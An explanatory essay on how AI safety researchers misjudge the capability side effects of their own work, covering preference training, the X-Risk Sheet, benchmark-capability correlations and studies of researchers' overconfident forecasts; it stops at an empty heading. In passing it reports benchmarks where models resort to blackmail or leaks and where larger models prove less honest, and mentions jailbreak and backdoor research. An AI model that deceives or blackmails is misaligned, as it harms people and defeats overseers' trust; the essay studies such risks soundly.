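# Correcting self-assessment bias when AI researchers judge the dual-use risk of their work

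## What dual-use risk means for safety research, and who judges it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Like research in biology or chemistry, it can carry dual-use risk, which is the chance that research done for a good purpose also helps cause harm, through misuse or by speeding up dangerous capabilities. In AI safety, the people who run a project usually estimate this risk themselves. Because people tend to expect their own plans to go well, these self-assessments may put the risk too low.

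Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a method behind most chatbots, and it shows how a safety project can make a system more capable. People compare answers from a language model, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people choose. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also makes systems more likely to respond helpfully, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. For example, someone choosing between two answers to a coding question will tend to pick the one that works. Users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, so a model that learns their preferences tends to get smarter.

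Work on improving human feedback is a substantial part of safety research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and the largest group, 31 papers, was on this topic.

A capability externality is a gain in general AI capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with a team that wants to improve on model A's safety test score. The team could build model B, which does better on the test and no better at anything else, or model C, which does better on the test and is also more accurate or better at reasoning on ordinary tasks. Only C comes with a capability externality. If the team reports only the safety score, nobody can tell B from C.

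Projects with the same label can have very different side effects. For example, two teams could both say they work on truthfulness. One might make a model more honest, or better calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The other might make the model more accurate, which is plainly a capability gain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of capability gains on safety mixed, since a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but could also do more damage under malicious direction. A researcher therefore has to judge both how large the gain will be and how much it matters, and can be wrong about either. These judgments also matter for policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the fixed-share rules Gan tested, a lab loses little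 by committing computing power to safety before it knows what the safety technology will look like, unless the safety work also advances capability.

Safety research can lead to two other harms. One is direct misuse of a finding, such as a published method for getting past a model's safeguards. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds a less obvious example: techniques that give people fine control over a model's behaviour also give that control to malicious people. The paper recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of this risk. The other harm is faster deployment. If a safety method makes a system look safe, its developer may release it sooner, which is harmful if the method works less well than it seems to. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika treated this mostly as a future danger, because many companies then had no credible safety effort that could falsely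 reassure them.

The main subject here is capability externality, which can arise in ordinary safety projects, including those whose findings would not help a criminal. It is also the easiest of the three to check, at least in part, because a team can run its method and see whether scores on general benchmarks go up. There is no similar test for whether a paper led a company to launch a product earlier.

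### Who makes the judgement now

The author is usually the first to judge a paper's dual-use risk, and often nobody else judges it afterwards. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist, and one item is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, contains a typical answer, a "yes" with one sentence pointing to a section that covers dual use, over-refusal (a model declining harmless requests) and a false sense of security. This is a proper answer, but the item only concerns whether a discussion exists, so authors can truthfully tick "yes" whether they think the risk is tiny or large. The conference's guidance also leans towards misuse. Its example of a harm worth mentioning is that better image generators could help people make deepfakes. An author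 whose method makes models a bit better at everything might reasonably conclude that the item doesn't apply to their work.

Inside companies, managers have a say, mostly over publication. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before release, to keep its competitive edge. *on closed door ai safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former staff at the large labs. Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, said decisions were made case by case. In one account, the company weighed the good a paper might do against dual-use risk and commercial cost, and leaned towards publishing. The accounts are partly anonymous and the post's author calls the piece speculative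 in places, so they are weak evidence of how any company decides.

A commercial review may catch some capability externalities by accident, since a company has reason to hold back a paper that would help a rival build better models. But by then the lab that did the work already has the capability gain, and its managers may well count it as a benefit.

The labs have said little publicly about this step. Google DeepMind (2025) mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews ethics and safety assessments. Twelve developers have published frontier safety policies, which the evaluator METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set capability thresholds for models rather than individual projects. A threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. One safety project that makes a model slightly more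 capable would rarely push it over a threshold, but a hundred such projects might. The fullest description of a procedure comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in 2023 that the company treats no research area as safe to publish in full, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish. Outsiders cannot learn from these sources what a lab predicted for a particular project or whether the prediction came true.

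Funders could ask applicants about capability side effects before the work starts, when the answer could still change the plan. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The call explains at length which dangers the research should address and warns applicants that they may have to connect their proposal to them, but it has no question about capability side effects. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) rules out nine kinds of project, including product engineering and stand-alone jailbreak hunting, but the list doesn't include side effects on capability. The problem does appear among the agenda's research questions, one of which is whether richer world models make AI systems more robust or mainly better at getting around constraints.

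The clearest rule comes from a 2026 funding call, backed by Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind among others, on the safety of interacting AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, a proposal that mainly offers better task performance, with safety analysis as secondary or an afterthought, is "out of scope regardless of framing". This wording suggests that the funders expect some applicants to present capability work as safety work. But the rule is based on a project's main purpose, so preference training, proposed as a safety technique with a safety analysis at its centre, could have met it. The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* include rigour, potential impact and cost, but none addresses the capability gains that a real safety project might also cause.

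### Some terms from forecasting

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of error comes from the study of plans and budgets. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go better, cost less and do less harm than they do. A couple shows it when they sincerely expect their new kitchen to take six weeks and it takes longer. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately shading a forecast to win approval or funding. Their builder does this by privately expecting ten weeks but saying six to get the job. The two forecasts are identical on paper, but a warning about overconfidence might help only the couple, because the builder already expects the work to take longer.

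The couple reached six weeks by adding up the time for each job, such as a week to strip the room and two for plumbing and wiring. Forecasting from a project's own details like this is the inside view. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out. Suppose the couple can find twenty finished kitchens of about the same size in their neighbourhood. Those twenty are the reference class, the completed, comparable projects whose outcomes they use to forecast their own. A base rate is the share of projects in a reference class that had a particular outcome. If fourteen of the twenty kitchens took longer than six weeks, the base rate of running past six weeks is 70 percent.

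For a safety researcher, the inside view is the argument that their particular method won't do much for capabilities. That argument may be good. The outside view requires a list of past safety projects and some record of how they affected capabilities, which is hard to come by.

Reference class forecasting replaces or adjusts a project's own forecast using the distribution of outcomes in its reference class. The adjustment is often an uplift factor, the amount by which a forecaster raises a forecast to offset known bias. If similar kitchen renovations take 50 percent longer than their owners expect, the uplift is 50 percent, and a forecast of six weeks becomes nine. Road and railway planners make these corrections using cost records that the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and others collected.

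AI researchers already use "uplift" to mean something else. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide. A test of whether a chatbot helps a novice towards a biological weapon measures this kind of uplift. An uplift factor is a correction to someone's forecast, not a measure of what a model does for its user.

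### Biased, or only noisy?

The question is whether researchers underestimate the capability externality of their own safety projects on average, or whether they err by about as much and as often in each direction. An error that leans one way on average is bias, and scatter around the average is noise. Both make an estimate unreliable, but the remedy for one can make the other worse.

An invented example shows why. In each of the two teams below, four members guess how many points their safety method will add to a model's score on a general benchmark. The true figure is 4 for both teams. The teams are equally wrong overall, as measured by average squared error (the gap between guess and truth, squared and averaged over the four guesses).

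| | Biased team | Noisy team |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 7, 2, 6 |
| Average guess | 1.5 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Squared error if the team uses its average guess | 6.25 | 0 |
| Average squared error after adding 2.5 to every guess | 0.25 | 12.75 |

Adding 2.5 points, which is what an uplift factor would do here, nearly cures the biased team. Applied to the noisy team it almost doubles the error. Averaging does the reverse: it rescues the noisy team completely and leaves the biased one about where it was. The general rule behind the table is

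average squared error = bias² + variance,

where variance measures the scatter. Averaging *n* independent guesses divides the variance by *n* and leaves the bias alone. "Independent" matters a lot in that sentence. Colleagues who have talked a project over for months, or who all came up through the same small field, may share a blind spot, and asking more of them just produces the same low number again with more confidence.

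Diagnosing bias takes many predictions. On a single project, a team that predicts no capability gain may be right, and a team that turns out wrong may have been unlucky. Even many predictions can mislead, depending on which projects are included. Suppose the noisy team's four guesses came from separate projects, each with a true gain of 4 points, and a funder approved only projects with a predicted gain below 3. The projects guessed at 1 and 2 would go ahead, and both would produce larger gains than predicted. Anyone who studied only the approved projects would find that researchers underrated the risk every time, although the four guesses show no overall bias. Raising the low guesses would still make sense, but the high ones would need to be lowered, and a uniform uplift factor raises them all.

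Researchers could also overstate the risk of their work. In the LessWrong discussion *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, about reverse-engineering how models work internally, one commenter argues that the forum rewards people for being "capabilities cautious" more than is reasonable. A researcher who wants the forum's approval has a motive to overstate the risk, while one who wants a grant or a publication has a motive to understate it. This is one commenter's impression and shouldn't carry much weight, but it is a reason to measure the direction of the error before correcting for it. Measuring it requires predictions that researchers wrote down before the work began and that are specific enough for a later result to prove wrong, unlike a "yes" on a conference checklist.

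## Writing a self-assessment that others can check

An uplift factor needs a number to work on. If a researcher writes "negligible risk", there is nothing to raise by 50 percent.

Suppose a team wants to improve a language model's calibration, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. The team expects this to improve the model's general abilities very little, and it has to write down that expectation before starting.

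### The X-Risk Sheet

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form for this, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Eight of its fifteen questions are about ways the work could make advanced AI safer. Six are about the safety-capabilities balance, which is how much the work improves safety compared with how much it improves general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and accuracy on ordinary tasks. The last question leaves room for clarifications.

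Authors answer two of those six in writing. They explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and they name a way in which it could speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks. The remaining four have boxes to tick:

- Does the work make progress on tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals? The long list of these includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions.
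- Does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict how well people do at the skill?
- Does the work improve safety along with, or by way of, other capabilities?

The request to name a harm is probably the most useful item, because it makes authors argue against themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that they and their colleagues had built to test whether AI agents behave morally. Under this item, they disclosed that they had modified a software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. They wrote that this contributes to general capabilities research, an effect that a reader thinking only about moral behaviour in games would be unlikely to guess.

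They then left the "general goals" box empty, although efficiency is on the list. They explained that other tools already offered similar speedups, so the extra effect was small. That may well be right, but the sheet contains no estimate of the effect that others could check against the facts.

The same problem affects their sheet for *Neural Cleanse*, a paper by other researchers on finding and removing backdoors hidden in neural networks. According to the sheet, the method solves a very specific problem and is "unlikely to be useful for improving general capabilities". The reasoning is sensible, but "unlikely" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, and the sheet doesn't specify how large an improvement would count or when to check for one. The X-Risk Sheet helps an author much more than a conference's impact statement does, mainly because it lists places where a side effect might be overlooked,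 but it doesn't make the author commit to a prediction.

### Two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety metric and how much it changes metrics that go up with general capability. For image models, the capability metric might be accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. More cautious researchers can aim for a method that leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged.

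Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate ordinary image models also tend to be better at it, so a team could raise its anomaly detection score just by building a better image classifier. Their plot of the two scores also shows that some methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

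Researchers should report the changes in safety and capability side by side, rather than calculate a "safety-capabilities ratio", a term the paper uses loosely. Six points on a calibration test and two points on a reasoning test aren't in the same units, and the ratio would change if either test used a different scale. It would also become very large whenever the capability change was close to zero, which is the result a careful team hopes for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranks whole models separately for capability and for risky behaviour. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, it topped both capability rankings and came ninth on the risk index.

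### The capabilities correlation

Taking both measurements takes time and computing power. A team could avoid some of that work if it already knew that its safety metric was unrelated to capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether this was true of many popular safety benchmarks. The title is their word for passing off capability gains as progress on safety.

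They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered things like school mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. They put the scores in a matrix, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

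Next they boiled each row down to one number. A simple average would have been one way to do it. They used the first principal component instead, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Benchmarks that move together with many others get more weight. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores. Among the models the paper lists, it ranged from −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model.

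Finally, they scored the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place off, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly reversed ones give −100%.

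For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
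| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is the aim of preference training. A developer could score higher on either one by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

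Ren and colleagues also conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are separable from capability. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both belong to what they call machine ethics, yet their correlations with capability are at opposite ends of the table. Results also differ among tests of robustness to hostile inputs. An older test built from deliberately tricky sentences had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests all had negative correlations. For most areas, Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments both for and against the topic being distinct from capability, then use the measured correlations to settle the question.

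This is good evidence that a plausible argument isn't enough. It doesn't show how often researchers guess wrong, because the paper doesn't report that anyone wrote down a guess for each benchmark before seeing the result. But intuition was right in one case, knowledge useful in building weapons. Ren and colleagues skipped the arguments there because the direction was obvious, and the correlations came out between −81% and −88%.

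For the calibration team, the most useful result is about how to score calibration. One common metric is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what actually happened. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues point out that it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term,

where the refinement term shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Imagine that model A gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a total of 0.24. Model B gives every answer 80 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. B wins easily on the Brier score even though A is the one with perfect calibration. Across real chat models, the correlation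 between Brier score and accuracy was 95.5%. For a metric that uses only the calibration part, it was 20.1%. The team should use that one.

### Newer models, newer benchmarks

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. The closest study to a repeat is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability benchmarks more closely than they tracked one another. The main findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

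One of their cases shows how a safety score can go up for the wrong reason. BBQ is a test of social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

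*Safetywashing* found that the relationship between safety and capability varies by benchmark, and newer work also shows this. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) and less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to make unsafe choices, found almost no correlation between safety and capability (about 0.10). It measured capability using the Chatbot Arena score, which *Safetywashing* had examined as a measure of alignment.

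By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers over many steps and found that models that followed instructions better also tended to be safer. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer.

Some of the disagreement is real, since these benchmarks test different behaviour, but some probably comes from small samples. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off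 between two safety benchmarks also vanished as the correlation between them went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that test scores correlate more strongly when the models' release dates are far apart. A 2019 model will score lower than a 2025 model on almost any test, so including both makes unrelated tests appear related.

The broad finding from 2024 has held up, but a team should recalculate a benchmark's correlation on a decent number of current models of similar age instead of copying it from an old paper.

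### From correlation to the effect of one method

The calibration team can't learn what its own method will do from even an excellent correlation study, because such a study compares finished models that differ in size, data, age and developer. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that the *Safetywashing* researchers posted online, one reader suggested that capable models might score well on safety simply because they came out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply. The reader also noted that people could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and might not persist in future models.

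Because MT-Bench has a 78.7% correlation with capabilities, a higher MT-Bench score is, by itself, poor evidence of a safety gain. The correlation doesn't measure how much preference training causes capabilities to improve. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that work evaluated on an uncorrelated benchmark leaves capabilities unchanged. A team could choose a safety benchmark with a correlation of zero and still raise capabilities a lot, for instance because its safety training data happened to include many well-explained solutions to hard problems.

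To isolate the method's effect, the team needs two copies of the same model. One copy gets the calibration training. The control gets the same questions and number of training steps, but without the part that teaches confidence. The team then runs both on general benchmarks, and the difference in their scores estimates the method's capability externality on that model.

The test has to be large enough to detect a small difference. Say both copies get about 70 percent of 1,000 questions right. If each copy answered its own separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

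√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02,

or 2 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval would stretch about 4 points either way. A real gain of 2 points could easily look like nothing. Using the same questions for both copies helps a lot. If one copy is right and the other wrong on only 6 percent of them, the interval narrows to about 1.5 points either way, and with 10,000 questions it is about half a point. The team should also repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same recipe can give slightly different models. If it still finds no difference, it should report the interval as well. "No significant gain" from a small test leaves plenty of room for one.

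### Side effects that arrive later

A controlled test covers only the method as it is today, and other people may make it more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example in their sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image models harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered pictures. The method lowered ordinary accuracy and made training considerably more expensive, so any before-and-after test would have shown no gain in overall performance. But other researchers found that a form of adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this result in the sheet and treat it as a one-off with limited potential.

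A benchmark's role can also change once it becomes popular. GPQA's creators hoped that its difficult science questions would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, reports an analysis much like Ren and colleagues', in which the hardest set of GPQA questions had more weight in general capability than any other benchmark. A team that reported a better GPQA score as a safety result would now be reporting a capability gain.

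Rules about proper use don't seem to prevent this kind of drift. A researcher can require everyone to compare safety methods on one fixed model, so that nobody wins by using a more capable one. But Ren and colleagues write that such norms have historically been weak. Early work on whether image models could handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, and later work drifted away from them. Once a benchmark is popular and developers train with it in mind, a rising score may not even mean that the models have improved at what it was meant to test.

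### Turning "negligible" into a prediction

No current benchmark can measure what other people will do with a method in two years, but the team can predict it. For others to be able to check the prediction, it needs a probability, a specific outcome, a date and a named judge.

Wang and colleagues came close to this. They had found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leaks. Before testing another batch of models, they predicted that the correlation for all the models together would lie between −0.20 and 0.25, with an uncertainty interval that excluded −0.44. The result was −0.16, but the interval still included −0.44, so anyone can see that the prediction was only half right. However, they gave no probability, and they acknowledge that their notes have no independent timestamp, so readers have to trust them about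 when they made the prediction.

For the calibration project, a poor entry might be:

> Our method targets calibration, which is distinct from general capability. We consider the dual-use risk negligible.

A good entry for the same project, with invented details, might be:

> We give a 15% probability that our method raises accuracy by at least 1 percentage point on the three general benchmarks listed in our protocol, which have 10,000 questions in total. We will train five pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same open model and are trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, but only one is trained to state its confidence. We will average the difference in accuracy across the five pairs. Ana Ruiz, who works at another university and has no stake in the project, will run the tests and publish the result by 31 March 2027. If she cannot, the prediction counts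 as unresolved. We also give a 10% probability that, by 31 December 2028, someone outside our team publishes a version of the method that raises accuracy on a general benchmark by at least 1 percentage point over a matched control. Dr Ruiz will check the papers that cite ours.

A reader can disagree with the good entry's figure of 15 percent, and the outcome will be known by April 2027. The entry contains no claim that the project is safer, and its numbers may be badly wrong. Dr Ruiz should keep a dated copy from before the work starts, so that nobody can change the entry unnoticed.

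A team could still game this format by choosing a high threshold. Almost any safety project could truthfully put the chance of a 10-point gain at 1 percent. Giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as 15 percent for a 1-point gain and 3 percent for a 3-point gain, makes this harder. The judge could also choose the benchmarks, since a team that suspects its method helps with mathematics might otherwise leave mathematics out.

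Predictions with distant dates need a metric that will still work when the date arrives. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A benchmark that is difficult in 2026 may therefore be useless for a prediction about the end of 2028. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and an entry could name that index as its metric.

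Even a well-worded prediction about later use can't be fully checked, because a company that used the method to improve an unreleased model would have little reason to publish the fact. Whatever use Dr Ruiz finds is therefore a minimum, and the team should not treat a "no" at the end of 2028 as proof that nobody used the method.

Researchers can put their excuses into the same form. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an undated forum post, suggests that relaxed attitudes to capability side effects could come from motivated reasoning, because people want to carry on with their research. Its author still mostly agrees with the relaxed view, because someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. A team that relies on this prediction can name the result it expects from a rival group, give a probability and a date, and let the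 judge look for the rival's paper.

Once the answers are known, anyone can score the team with the same Brier score that Ren and colleagues used on models. A team that gave a 15 percent chance of a gain scores 0.15² ≈ 0.02 if no gain appeared and 0.85² ≈ 0.72 if it did. Nobody can score a team that wrote "negligible" instead of a probability.

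## How far researchers misjudge their own work

No published study seems to have scored safety researchers' forecasts of their own capability externalities, and few teams write down forecasts that such a study could use. There is better evidence on how researchers judge the quality of their work, their own conduct while doing it and, in biology, whether someone could misuse it. The evidence on quality is the strongest, because authors gave numerical predictions and learned the answers a few months later.

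### Predicting whether a paper will get in

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers judge complete papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked everyone who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS in 2021 how likely the conference was to accept it, as a probability. The survey opened four days after the submission deadline. It told authors that reviewers and co-authors wouldn't see their answers, and that NeurIPS had accepted about 21 percent of submissions over the previous four years.

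Researchers who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 gave 9,907 estimates of their papers' chances of acceptance, covering 6,278 papers. The median estimate was 70 percent, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8 percent of submissions that year. About half the estimates were 75 percent or higher, and more than one in twenty were 100 percent.

These authors were told the base rate was 21 percent and mostly ignored it. Answering 21 percent every time would have given them an average Brier score of about 0.2, where lower is better. The actual average was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. Authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33, still much worse than if they had answered 21 percent.

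The size of the error varied with the forecast. Forecasts up to 35 percent matched the real acceptance rates quite well. Above 35 percent, they had no relationship to the outcome, so an author who said 90 percent was no more likely to have a paper accepted than one who said 50. A single correction factor therefore wouldn't fix the forecasts. Dividing each one by 2.7, the ratio of 70 to 25.8, would bring the typical forecast down to the right level. But it would turn 90 percent into 33 and 40 percent into 15, although the two groups of papers had about the same chance of acceptance, and it would make the low forecasts, which were already about right, too low.

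The survey received only 26.7 percent of the possible answers, and the authors who didn't reply may have been more modest. Their papers probably weren't much better or worse than the respondents' papers, since 27 percent of the answers concerned papers that NeurIPS went on to accept. Rastogi and colleagues also point out that authors who feared a leak to reviewers had a reason to exaggerate. If many did, some of the gap is strategic misrepresentation rather than optimism bias.

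Acceptance also depends partly on luck. NeurIPS gave a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23 percent of them. This makes it hard for an author to predict whether one paper will be accepted, but it doesn't explain why authors' estimates were so high on average, since an author who thinks reviewing is close to a lottery should give an estimate close to 21 percent.

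Authors were better at comparing their own papers with each other. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors with several submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, to rank them by quality, and collected 1,342 rankings. ICML accepted about 38 percent of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26 percent of those they ranked lowest. Authors also estimated the chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well with reviewers as their highest-ranked one. Their average estimate was 36.6 percent, but this happened 42.2 percent of the time. That is still overconfident, but far less so than estimating 70 percent when the actual figure is 26 percent.

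A safety team with several projects might likewise be better at identifying the one with the most dual-use risk than at putting a probability on the risk of any of them. The ranking would have to be honest, though. Only 59.4 percent of the ICML authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if the conference used it to make decisions, and researchers would face the same pressure if their self-assessment determined whether a project got funded.

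### Rating their own conduct

Researchers who misjudge a paper's chances may still judge their own behaviour fairly. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) reports a survey of researchers at Sweden's state-funded universities. The government's statistics agency invited 33,290 people, and 11,050 took part. They read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and trying not to harm people, animals or the environment. They then rated how well they followed the rules on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they did so as well as other researchers in their field.

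About 44 percent of researchers rated themselves above their peers, 55 percent rated themselves equal, and less than 1 percent rated themselves below. The average rating was 4.65, about three quarters of a standard deviation above the midpoint. The same pattern appeared in every academic field and was strongest in medicine.

Few people chose the lower half of the scale, which suggests that the ratings are inflated. If everyone had compared themselves accurately with the average of their peers, the high and low ratings would have roughly balanced out at 4. Lindkvist and colleagues give a weaker argument for inflation, that most of a group can't be better than its median member. This doesn't quite apply because 44 percent isn't a majority.

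Respondents also favored their own fields. Twenty-nine percent said researchers in their field followed good practice more than researchers elsewhere did, while 8 percent said they followed it less. A safety researcher who asks another safety researcher for a second opinion may therefore get an answer as generous as their own.

The survey can't show which respondents were wrong, because nobody observed how they behaved. Two thirds of those invited didn't reply. Only one of the eight rules concerns harm, so someone could have answered with careful record-keeping in mind. The survey is reasonable evidence that researchers have a flattering view of themselves, but weak evidence of how they would judge a particular project's side effects.

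### What authors write about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. In 185 of them, about 10 percent, the researchers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The conference allowed this for very theoretical work, and it happened in about a quarter of the theory papers, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications.

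The rest of the statements leaned positive. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words that Ashurst and colleagues classed as synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 classed as synonyms of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". Counting words is crude, since "improves" adds to the positive total whether a method improves fraud detection or surveillance. But a closer reading of a smaller sample of 300 statements gave a similar impression. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the contents of these statements by theme. Some authors listed only benefits, and some denied that their work could do any harm.

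The findings on benefits are the most relevant to capability externality. Efficiency came up in 30 percent of the statements, the ability of a method to generalise in 15 percent and accuracy in 13 percent, and authors mostly presented these as good consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count many of these improvements as gains in general capability. So an author may describe a capability gain correctly but leave it out of the risks because it looks like a selling point.

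*MLE Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do machine-learning engineering, is a recent example, though it isn't a safety paper. In the NeurIPS checklist, its authors admit that they discuss benefits more concretely than risks. They list higher productivity in machine-learning engineering as a benefit. The risks they say need more discussion include unsafe changes to models and greater use of computing power, but not faster AI development.

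Other authors acknowledge a possible harm but argue that their paper adds little to it. One team in Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample wrote that its method improves on existing ones but "does not introduce a radical new capability", and so is unlikely to make misuse easier. This may be true, but every team in a fast-moving field could make the same argument about its own paper, and the field would still end up with a radical new capability.

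Broader impact statements are not a reliable record of what authors believed, because many authors put little effort into them. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. Of those who had, 84 percent wrote the statement without help from outside the team, and most spent less than two hours on it. Even so, 43 percent were confident that it met the requirement. More than three quarters thought that reviewers had ignored the statements. One respondent admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it". The sample is small and was recruited online, so the percentages are rough.

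### Later statements

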